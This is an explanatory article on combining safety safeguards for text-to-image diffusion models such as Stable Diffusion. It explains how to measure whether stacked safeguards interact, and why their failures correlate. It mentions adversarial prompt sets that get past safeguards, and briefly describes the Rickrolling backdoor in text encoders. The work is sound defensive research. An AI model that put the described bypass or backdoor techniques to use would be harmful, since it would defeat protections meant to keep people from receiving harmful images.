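# Combining safeguards for text-to-image generators: whether they stack and how their gains interact

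## Where safeguards attach to an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open example, was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web. These include pornography, gore and hateful material, and the model can reproduce all of it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested version 1.4 on 4,703 real users' prompts, chosen because they were likely to lead to such pictures. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the results as inappropriate, although only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording.

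A safeguard is any component that developers add to a generator to reduce harmful output. It can check the prompt, alter the numbers that represent the prompt, change the model, steer the process that forms the picture, or inspect the finished picture. Two or more safeguards on the same generator form a stack. How well a stack works depends on what each safeguard passes to the next, and therefore on how the generator is built.

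### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). "Latent" refers to a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, has an encoder that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that restores it. The generator works on this grid, which takes far less computing than working on pixels.

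A tokenizer splits a prompt, such as "a woman reading on a beach", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder converts the tokens into a list of vectors, one per token, called the prompt embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text encoder is a fixed copy of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The later stages of the generator use only this embedding and never receive the words themselves.

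The sampler now fills the latent grid with random noise. The denoiser, a large neural network, receives the noisy grid, the prompt embedding and the number of the current step, and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The sampler subtracts a little of that noise and feeds the result back in, usually about 50 times over. The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute

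$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$ come from positions in the partly formed image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the token vectors, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each position compares its query with every token's key and receives a weighted mix of the values, so the vector for "beach" can have a large weight in one part of the image and almost none in another. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into an image in a single pass.

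The published files are divided the same way. The model's public repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, has separate folders for the tokenizer, text encoder, denoiser, scheduler, autoencoder and safety checker. A developer can replace or wrap one part without changing the others, which partly explains why researchers have written so many add-on safeguards.

### Two kinds of guidance

Left to itself, the denoiser follows a prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the conditioning information (for a text model, the prompt) from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the two predictions:

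$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\,]$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the noisy latent grid at step $t$ and $c$ is the prompt embedding. $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the prediction with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ is the prediction with the real one. Their difference is the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and the guidance scale $s$ sets how far to go in that direction. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the sampler goes past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), images then match the prompt better but vary less. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, with $w = s-1$.

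This becomes a safety tool when the sampler replaces the empty prompt with a description of something unwanted. Each sampling step then moves away from what the model would draw for that description. This kind of steering is called negative guidance, and the familiar "negative prompt" is its simplest form.

Classifier guidance is older and works differently. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a separate classifier to recognise the content of noisy, half-finished images. At each step they computed its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image would most raise the probability of the wanted label $y$, and shifted the sample that way:

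$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(y \mid z_t)$$

where $w$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. Ho and Salimans had two complaints about this. An ordinary pretrained classifier will generally not do, because it has never met noisy images. And a step along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier, so a better score need not mean a better picture. For safety work another difference matters more. In classifier guidance the definition of the target sits in an outside network. In classifier-free guidance it comes from the denoiser's own predictions, and a safeguard that relies on them can steer away only from content that the denoiser still associates with the description.

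### Five points of attachment

| Point | What the safeguard receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter or rewriter | The user's words | Whether the request goes ahead, and in what wording |
| Embedding or text encoder | The tokens or their vectors | The vectors that reach the denoiser |
| Denoiser weights | Training examples, before any user arrives | The denoiser's response to every later prompt |
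| Sampling steps | The half-formed latent image, the embedding and the noise predictions | The direction of each step |
| Output moderator | The finished image | Whether the user gets it |

Prompt filters and rewriters often rely on language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives the examples of ORES, a rewriter that swaps restricted terms for safe alternatives, and GuardT2I, a filter that rejects adversarial prompts. Such modules work only from the prompt's text, and the 1.5% figure above shows how little a check for toxic wording alone would catch.

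Modules that act on the prompt embedding have more information to use. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) predicts a "toxic" component of the embedding, gives each token a harm score between 0 and 1, and scales the correction by that score, so a harmless word like "dog" barely changes. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) leaves CLIP frozen and adds a small network that maps the prompt's embedding into a space where harmful and benign concepts are easier to tell apart. Other developers retrain the text encoder itself. Kim and Qi point out that a retrained CLIP encoder can be reused in any other generator that uses CLIP. All of these methods, like prompt filters and rewriters, count as text-side safeguards because they act before the image begins to form.

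Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes the denoiser's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The change is the same for every request, so it cannot be strict with one user and lenient with another. Its advantage is permanence, because a user who runs an open model at home can delete a filter or a guidance rule from the code but cannot do the same with a change to the weights.

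Safeguards in the sampling steps can adapt to each image as it forms, but they slow generation. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a generator with an erased concept took 6.8 seconds per image, while a generator with either of two safeguards that intervene during sampling took about 9.8.

An output moderator is the only one of the five safeguards that examines the generated image. It runs after generation, so it can only pass the image or withhold it.

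### Four safeguards that recur

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, is the module that Schramowski and colleagues built, and it is the standard example of negative guidance. It adds one term to the classifier-free formula:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\,], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\,]$$

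The new embedding $c_S$ encodes an unsafe description, by default a list of twenty terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The bracket in $\gamma$ is the direction in which that description would pull the image, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The factor $\mu$ decides where to push. SLD compares the prediction for the user's prompt with the prediction for the unsafe description, number by number across the latent grid. Where the first minus the second falls below a threshold, $\mu$ grows with the size of the gap up to a cap of 1, and elsewhere it is zero. (The paper prints a "max" in the formula for $\mu$, but its explanation describes a cap.)

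Two further settings limit the damage to harmless pictures. A warm-up period leaves the first steps unchanged so that the composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that continue in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets. The weakest, which waits 15 steps, cut the share of flagged images from 39% to 29%. The strongest, which starts immediately, cut it to 9%, roughly the classifiers' false-alarm rate. When the original image would have shown nudity, the medium preset tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger ones something more like a dress.

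ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, uses almost the same arithmetic but moves it from sampling to training. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\theta^*$, and fine-tune a second copy, $\theta$, towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\,]$$

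Here $c$ is the embedding of the concept to erase, such as "nudity", and $\eta$ sets the strength. Training needs no image dataset. The copy being trained generates a partly denoised image of the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image with and without the concept's name, and the training target is the negatively guided combination of the two predictions. After 1,000 such updates, prompting the new denoiser with the concept's name steers it away from the concept.

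The choice of layers affects when an erasure applies. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it suits concepts that should be erased only when the prompt names them, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a visual concept even if the prompt does not mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity.

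SAFREE, from Yoon and colleagues, works mainly on the prompt embedding and needs no training. It starts from a list of unsafe phrases, whose embeddings span a subspace $C$ of the embedding space. To find the risky tokens in a prompt, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far the average lies from $C$. If leaving out a token moves the rest unusually far from the unsafe subspace, that token was drawing the prompt towards it. The cut-off is a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens. SAFREE then replaces each flagged vector $p$ with

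$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $(I - P_C)$ removes the part of the vector that lies in the unsafe subspace, and $P_I$ projects the result back into the space that the prompt's own embeddings span, so that the denoiser still receives something resembling a normal prompt. Vectors without a flag stay as they were.

SAFREE also acts during sampling. It uses the cleaned embedding for only some of the steps, and for more of them when the projection has changed the prompt more. With the published settings, the cut-off falls between 5 and 9 steps. During those steps, it also weakens coarse, low-frequency image features that the cleaned embedding has amplified. A single safeguard can therefore act at two of the five points, so two safeguards that appear to act separately on text and sampling may overlap.

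Stable Diffusion's safety checker is an output moderator. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), it passes the finished image through CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with stored text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude" and "sex". It blocks the image if its similarity to any concept exceeds a preset threshold. *UnsafeBench* matches these concepts only to sexual content, so violent images are outside the checker's scope.

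### How researchers score a safeguard

Most studies use other classifiers to judge the images. NudeNet detects nudity, and the version that Qu and colleagues describe was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures. Q16 covers a broader range of content, including violence and degradation. It compares an image's CLIP embedding with two reference vectors, for "morally positive" and "morally negative", which its developers tuned on 2,941 rated photographs. Researchers often combine the two classifiers and count an image as unsafe if either flags it, though both make mistakes.

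The test prompts come from shared collections. One is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from Schramowski and colleagues. The others are the adversarial sets Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and SneakyPrompt.

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that still yield a harmful image, so lower is safer. On P4D, Yoon and colleagues measured 98.7% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 38.4% with SAFREE. Some papers report the complement, the defense success rate, where higher is safer. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" can mislead because it counts the images in which the erased concept still appears, so lower is better.

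Erasure rate is the percentage fall in detected harmful content compared with the unprotected model. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. With version 1.4 as the unprotected model, the erasure rate is 48%.

Two more metrics measure the harm to ordinary use, normally on everyday captions from the COCO photo collection. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, it was 31.3 for the unprotected model and 28.5 for SLD's strongest preset. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a standard image-recognition network, and a lower value means a closer resemblance. The reference set is normally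 real photographs, but Yoon and colleagues used the unprotected model's own images, so their FID measures how much the safeguard changed the output. The 50.5 they report for SLD's strongest preset is therefore not comparable with the 18.8 in SLD's own paper.

### What "plug-in" promises

Yoon and colleagues call SAFREE a "plug-and-play" mechanism for any diffusion-based generator. When they attached it to Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser has a different architecture, attack success on P4D fell from 71.5% to 27.1%. This supports the claim that SAFREE can be moved between generators, but it does not show what happens when another safeguard is already in place.

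"Plug-in" safeguards can be combined without software errors when their input and output formats match. SAFREE takes in a list of token vectors and returns a list of the same shape, so any denoiser that accepts the original will accept the cleaned version. SLD takes in noise predictions and returns a noise prediction. But each module also depends on what the numbers mean, and another safeguard may have changed that. SLD works if the denoiser's prediction for an unsafe description points towards unsafe imagery, and ESD's training changes that prediction. Placing SAFREE ahead of SLD alters the prompt embedding, and with it the comparison that determines where SLD pushes. This doesn't prove that a given pair will fail, since a change upstream could just as easily make the next module's job easier. But an operator can't tell from matching formats whether a pair will protect well, and *Prompt-Based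 Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs that connect without difficulty and protect hardly better, or even worse, than one member alone.

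## What it means for two safeguards to stack

The claim that two safeguards stack can be weak or strong, depending on what the combination is compared with. Testing it requires four failure rates, measured on the same prompts with the same classifier. Let $q_0$ be the share of prompts that yield a harmful image from the unprotected generator, $q_A$ the share with safeguard A alone, $q_B$ with safeguard B alone, and $q_{AB}$ with both. The table gives three tests and the threshold each sets for $q_{AB}$ in an invented example where $q_0$ is 80% and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are both 40%.

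| Test | Condition | Bar in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The pair beats no safeguard | $q_{AB} < q_0$ | below 80% |
| The pair beats its better member | $q_{AB} < \min(q_A, q_B)$ | below 40% |
| The pair meets or beats the independence expectation | $q_{AB} \le q_A q_B / q_0$ | 20% or lower |

The tests become stricter from top to bottom if neither safeguard does harm on its own. A pair that fails on 50% of the prompts is safer than the generator without safeguards, but the operator would get fewer failures by switching one of the two safeguards off.

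The independence expectation is the failure rate a pair would have if each safeguard removed the same fraction of failures with or without the other. In the example, each safeguard alone removes half of the failures. If B also removes half of what A leaves behind, a quarter of the original 80% remains, which is 20%. Dividing the observed rate by this expectation gives the interaction ratio:

$$R = \frac{q_{AB}}{q_A q_B / q_0} = \frac{q_{AB}\, q_0}{q_A\, q_B}$$

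An interaction ratio below 1 means the pair does better than it would if the two safeguards acted independently, and a ratio above 1 means it does worse. If the pair fails on 15% of the prompts, it passes all three tests, and its interaction ratio is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

General accounts of layered defence often leave out the division by $q_0$. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that, when failures are independent, an attacker's chance of getting past every layer is the product of the layers' miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the same rule with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, and so would all fail together once in ten billion. The rule suits a setting in which every attack would succeed without protection, but the bare generator in the example already produces nothing harmful on 20% of the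 prompts. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, which wrongly counts those prompts as successes for both safeguards.

Pharmacologists avoid the mistake by measuring each drug against an untreated control. Their version of the independence expectation is Bliss independence, and *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* illustrates it with two drugs that each hold tumour growth to 40% of the control's. The prediction for the pair is 16% of the control's growth, and anything lower counts as synergy. For safeguards, the control is the unprotected generator. If it fails 80% of the time and each of two safeguards alone lowers that to 40%, each safeguard's failure rate is 50% of the control's, and the prediction for the pair is 25% of the control's.

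Estimating an interaction ratio precisely also takes many prompts. If a researcher tests each of the four conditions on a separate sample of 100 prompts, the ratio of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.35, so the two safeguards could easily work less well together than they would if they were independent. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 0.9.

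### Synergy on one scale, redundancy on another

With the same four numbers, the two safeguards are synergistic on the ratio scale but partly redundant on the difference scale. Each safeguard alone removes 40 percentage points of failure, so the single gains add up to 80 points, but the pair removes only 65.

The same problem arises in factorial medical trials, in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) defines interaction on the difference scale as $p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$, where $p_{11}$ is the event rate with both treatments and $p_{00}$ the rate with neither. On the ratio scale it is $p_{11}p_{00}/(p_{10}p_{01})$, which is the interaction ratio in different notation. The paper also defines interaction on a scale based on odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of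 no event. In the example, no interaction would mean a failure rate of 20% on the ratio scale, 10% on the odds scale and 0% on the difference scale. An observed rate of 15% is therefore better than no interaction on the ratio scale but worse on the other two.

Such disagreement is built into the arithmetic. Subtracting the difference-scale expectation from the ratio-scale one leaves

$$\frac{q_A q_B}{q_0} - (q_A + q_B - q_0) = \frac{(q_0 - q_A)(q_0 - q_B)}{q_0}$$

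which is positive whenever both safeguards work. Any pair whose failure rate lies in that gap is synergistic by one measure and redundant by the other. The stronger the two safeguards, the wider the gap. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule: when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale.

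The ratio scale is usually more informative for safeguards because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. If two modules each cut failures from 80% to 30%, their separate gains add up to 100 percentage points, but even a perfect pair could remove only 80. Every such pair would therefore count as redundant on the difference scale. The difference scale is still useful for measuring how many more harmful images the second module prevents. For example, module B might prevent 40 harmful images per hundred prompts when added to the bare generator and 25 when added to module A.

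Neither scale shows whether adding a second module was the best way to get the extra safety. In a simulated case from *Analysis of drug combinations*, four units of either drug have a 25% effect, so Bliss independence counts any combined effect above about 43% as synergy. Yet eight units of one drug alone have a 91% effect. Safeguards also come in different strengths, such as the presets of Safe Latent Diffusion, so a fair test of a pair would include the first module alone, at a higher setting that damages image quality as much as the pair does.

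### Why safeguards miss the same prompts

Independence is a convenient benchmark, but there is little reason to expect it. Take two filters, and let $m_A = q_A/q_0$ and $m_B = q_B/q_0$ be the shares of harmful cases that each one misses. The chance that both miss the same case is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \text{cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two filters tend to miss the same cases and negative when they tend to miss different ones. The pair's interaction ratio is $1 + \text{cov}(A,B)/(m_A m_B)$.

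*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why a positive value is the normal result, even for components whose makers never communicate. The paper is about safety-critical software in which two separately written programs do the same job, but its reasoning also applies to safeguards. Some inputs are harder than others. When one component fails on an unknown input, that input is probably hard, so the other component is more likely to fail too.

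Suppose half of the harmful prompts are easy, and each filter misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each filter misses 90%. Each filter then misses 50% of all harmful prompts, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss 25%. But if the filters fail independently only within each group, both miss 1% of the easy prompts and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. The interaction ratio is therefore 41/25, or 1.64, even though the filters' failures are independent within each group.

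In a classic 1986 experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-interception program from one specification, and told them not to discuss the work. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some students made the same mistake. For example, more than one overlooked one of the two ways in which a calculated angle can show that three points lie on a straight line.

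Redundancy still improved reliability, though correlated failures reduced the gain. According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems that took a majority vote among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

AI-written programs also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures, where independence predicts about 115. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) found that groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain possible under independence. When all the programs came from the same model, their failures overlapped more and the figure fell below 30%.

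Image safeguards often have a common origin as well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE, Safe Latent Diffusion and the safety checker all use CLIP to encode a fixed list of unsafe phrases. A harmful request that CLIP places far from those phrases is likely to get past more than one of these safeguards. Training data and choice of target can also leave safeguards with the same gaps. For example, a denoiser with "nudity" erased and a safety checker that detects only sexual content will both let violent images through.

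Pharmacology has a term for this too. Bliss included a "susceptibility correlation" $r$ in his formula for two agents, which *Drug Combinations* gives as

$$E_{AB} = E_A + E_B(1 - E_A)(1 - r)$$

where $E$ is the fraction affected and A is the stronger agent. With $r = 0$ this is the independence expectation. With $r = 1$ the pair does no better than A alone. A correlation of 0.5 between the safeguards in the opening example would give a failure rate of 30%, halfway between the 40% of a single module and the 20% of an independent pair.

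Covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that components built by different methods can in theory do better than independent ones if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose that the second filter in the invented case misses 90% of the prompts that are easy for the first filter and 10% of those that are hard for it. Only 9% of the harmful prompts now get past both filters, and the interaction ratio drops to 0.36. The possibility of negative covariance is the best argument for combining safeguards that use different evidence, such as a text-side module and a classifier trained on images. Using different evidence doesn't guarantee a good pair, because a very different but weak partner may still miss most of what the stronger module misses. An operator also can't determine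 the covariance from a description of the two methods. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between components instead of assuming there is none.

### Blocking an image and changing it

The covariance formula fits safeguards that only block, such as a prompt filter that refuses requests or an output moderator that withholds images. Neither alters what it lets through. For a fixed set of prompts and images, two blockers together therefore never pass more harmful images than the better one alone, and their order doesn't affect which images reach the user. However, false refusals also accumulate as blockers are added.

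The relevant measure is the number of harmful images delivered per prompt submitted. Suppose a generator makes one image for each of 100 prompts, 20 of them harmful, and a moderator blocks 5 harmful images and 40 harmless ones. The number of harmful images the user receives falls from 20 to 15, but their share of the images delivered rises from 20% to 27%. A researcher who divided by the number of images delivered would wrongly conclude that the moderator had made the generator more dangerous.

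Most safeguards in open diffusion models change the prompt embedding, the denoiser or the sampling steps instead of blocking prompts or images, so the generator produces a different image. A new embedding or correction takes the sampler along a different path, and some prompts that used to give harmless images may now give harmful ones. The change also affects the next module's input.

In a hypothetical example, a generator with no safeguards produces 80 harmful images from 100 prompts, most of them blatant. An output moderator catches 70 and lets 10 through. A guidance module, used alone, reduces the 80 harmful images to 40, but many of these are partly covered or indistinct, and the moderator catches only 20 of them. The two safeguards together therefore let 20 harmful images through, twice as many as the moderator alone. If they acted independently, 5 would get through, so the interaction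 ratio is 4. An operator who adds the moderator to the guided generator may not notice the problem, because failures fall from 40 to 20, but one who adds guidance to the moderated generator will see them rise from 10 to 20.

One module can also help the next. If the first weakens a harmful request without neutralising it, the second may be able to stop the weakened request even though it would have failed on the original. Such a pair can beat the independence expectation even if the two modules fail on exactly the same prompts when tested separately. For safeguards that change generation, overlap in the modules' separate failures is therefore a poor guide to how the pair performs. The interaction ratio measures the combined effect of shared blind spots, interference and help.

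### Predicting conflicts in advance

Testing every pair of safeguards takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to have a rule that predicts which combinations are bad. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, the most developed attempt at such a rule for machine learning in general. Def\Con is designed to replace a simpler rule, that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). Makers of plug-in image safeguards rely on a similar intuition when they point out that their module works at a different place from the others.

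Two safeguards can conflict even when they act at different stages, as watermarking shows. To prove ownership of a model, its developer can add a secret trigger to the training data, such as a white patch that makes the model give a chosen answer. This trigger is a backdoor, a weakness that attackers also plant, so later fine-tuning the model to remove backdoors removes the watermark too. In Duddu and colleagues' tests on small pictures of clothing, the model gave the chosen answer on 99.9% of the marked images before such fine-tuning and on 10.2% afterwards.

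Def\Con looks for two causes of conflict: the later defence overwrites the earlier one's changes, or it removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on. The procedure is short:

1. Check whether the two defences act at the same stage.
2. If they do, look at the later one. A global change, meaning one that alters the whole model or all the training data, predicts a conflict. A local change, or none, predicts compatibility.
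3. If the stages differ, ask whether the earlier defence makes use of a weakness such as a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict compatibility.
4. If it does, ask whether the later defence protects against that weakness. If so, predict a conflict.

Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight pairs with known results from earlier research. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and on conflicting pairs, was 90%, compared with 40% for the simpler rule. That figure is somewhat inflated because Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to refine the procedure. In a better test, on 30 pairs that nobody had tried, Def\Con predicted 27 correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. This rose to 86% after changes to the defences' settings resolved one of the conflicts it had missed.

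In all three of its errors, it declared a pair of defences compatible when they conflicted, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. One pair combined adversarial training, which makes a classifier resistant to manipulated inputs, with pruning, which deletes parts of the network to remove backdoors. On a set of face images, accuracy under attack was 37% with adversarial training alone and zero after pruning. Duddu and colleagues suspect that both defences depended on the same parameters, a possibility their four questions do not cover.

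Def\Con applies to image safeguards only by analogy. It tests whether defences against different risks, such as theft and privacy leaks, each still work when combined. Duddu and colleagues excluded pairs with the same objective, but image safeguards usually share one, as when two modules both aim to prevent nudity. Their experiments used small image classifiers, and they list diffusion models among the systems they did not cover. Def\Con's output is also only yes or no, so it cannot distinguish an interaction ratio of 0.7 from one of 1.

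Applying Def\Con to concept erasure and negative guidance exposes another gap. Def\Con would predict that the two are compatible, because they act at different stages and erasure doesn't exploit a weakness. But Shin and colleagues found that prompt-based guidance did little for models with erased concepts. Def\Con checks whether the later defence destroys something the earlier one needs, so it misses cases like this one, where erasure comes first and weakens something that guidance needs.

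## Cleaning the prompt embedding and adding a second safeguard

Def\Con only predicts whether two defences will conflict, so finding out how well a pair performs requires testing it. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, by Qiu, Chen and colleagues, introduces a text-side safeguard called the Embedding Sanitizer and pairs it with each of eight other safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper also reports results for each safeguard alone, so readers can compare every pair with both of its members and with the independence expectation.

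### How the Embedding Sanitizer works

The Embedding Sanitizer sits between the text encoder and the denoiser. It contains two small networks. E-Net, a six-layer transformer, takes in the prompt embedding and produces a second list of vectors, one per token, which should hold only the harmful part of each token's meaning. S-Net, a simpler network with two layers, turns each of these vectors into a score from 0 to 1. The module then corrects every token:

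$$e_i' = e_i - \alpha\, s_i\, h_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the text encoder's vector for token $i$, $h_i$ is its harmful component, and $s_i$ is its score. The operator sets the overall strength $\alpha$. The denoiser receives only the corrected vectors $e_i'$.

The scores depend on context. S-Net gives "suit" 0.64 in "birthday suit" and 0.05 in "formal suit", a distinction a list of banned words would miss. In another example, "nude" scores 0.99 and "person" beside it scores 0.62, probably because the text encoder has already mixed some of the adjective's meaning into the noun's vector.

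Training the sanitizer requires no images. The developer chooses pairs of words, each with a target to remove and an anchor to replace it. Qiu and colleagues used one pair for each of seven categories of harm, such as "nude" and "dressed" or "violent" and "peaceful". By default the anchor is the target's opposite, but it can also be a broader term ("liquid" for "blood") or a blank. A program creates a toxic prompt by stringing together random tokens from the encoder's vocabulary and inserting target words at random positions. It then swaps each target for its anchor to create the matching harmless prompt. The sanitizer trained on 320,000 of these examples in about an hour.

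The prompts are gibberish, but they put the target words in many different contexts. When Qiu and colleagues used 50,000 fluent sentences from a language model instead, the erasure rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 99% to 64%. The smaller number of distinct prompts may explain part of that fall.

The obvious training goal is to make the cleaned embedding of the toxic prompt match the original embedding of the harmless one. This goal has a flaw. "Topless" is not a target word, so if the program happens to pick it, it appears in both prompts, and training then rewards the sanitizer for leaving it alone. Qiu and colleagues therefore clean both sides before comparing them:

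$$L = \lVert C(P_t) - C(P_a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert C(P_b) - F(P_b)\rVert^2$$

$F$ is the text encoder, and $C$ is the text encoder followed by the sanitizer. $P_t$ is the toxic prompt, $P_a$ is its harmless counterpart, and $P_b$ is an ordinary caption from COCO. Because the first term cleans both prompts, the sanitizer can treat "topless" like its near neighbour "nude" without a penalty. The change raised the score for "topless" from 0.03 to 0.44 and the erasure rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 57% to 85%.

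The first term alone would also reach a perfect value if the sanitizer turned every prompt into the same embedding. The second term, the benign loss, prevents this by penalising any change to ordinary captions. Its weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between erasing unsafe content and preserving ordinary captions. With $\lambda = 0$, erasure on MMA-Diffusion reached 96%, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions was only 27.07, against 31.31 for the unprotected model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the CLIP score was 31.25, but erasure was only 48%. Qiu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$.

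The training formula omits $\alpha$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, but the default in use is 3. If a strength of 1 moves "nude" roughly to "dressed", a strength of 3 moves it about three times as far in the same direction. A guidance scale above 1 similarly takes the sampler past the prompted prediction. An operator can change $\alpha$ at any time without retraining, for example to be stricter with a user who has repeatedly broken the rules.

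The sanitizer can be used with any generator that has the same text encoder. On Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5, its erasure rate ranged from 88% to 92% on the SneakyPrompt prompts and from 84% to 90% on MMA-Diffusion. Many newer generators have different encoders and would need a newly trained sanitizer. Some evidence suggests that the general approach works with other encoders. *Keep It CALM* (2026) removed a single pooled "unsafe" direction from the embeddings of three different encoders, and in all three the harmful prompts changed more than the harmless ones. *InGuard* (2026) applies another embedding cleaner, SAGE, to five newer open models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein, alongside a classifier for prompt embeddings and a detector that checks the partly generated image.

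Because users of an open model could delete the sanitizer, Qiu and colleagues also trained a text encoder to imitate the original encoder and the sanitizer together. This encoder averaged 81% erasure on the three adversarial sets, compared with 92% for the separate sanitizer.

### The eight partners

Three of the added safeguards are already familiar. The negative prompt listed the seven categories of harm, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) ran at its medium preset, and the concept erasure method was ESD-u, the version that changes the layers outside cross-attention.

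POSI is a prompt rewriter. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite harmful prompts from I2P and trained a smaller language model on the results. They then improved the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites when the Q16 classifier rated the resulting images safe and CLIP rated them a good match for the new wording.

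*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the generator's text encoder with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 165,000 groups, each containing a safe caption, a safe picture and an unsafe version of each. Some of the training losses pull the embeddings of unsafe items towards those of their safe counterparts, and others hold the embeddings of safe items in place so that existing generators can still use the encoder's output.

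*SafeGen* (2024) retrains the denoiser's self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information with one another. The training uses 100 groups of three pictures (a nude, the same nude under a thick mosaic, and a harmless photograph), always with a blank prompt. The retrained denoiser tends to cover nudity with a mosaic whatever the user wrote.

Rickrolling began as an attack, demonstrated in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), in which a malicious supplier hides triggers in a text encoder to make the generator draw something unrelated to the prompt. Qiu and colleagues turned it into a safeguard by using harmful words as the triggers and mapping them to an empty meaning.

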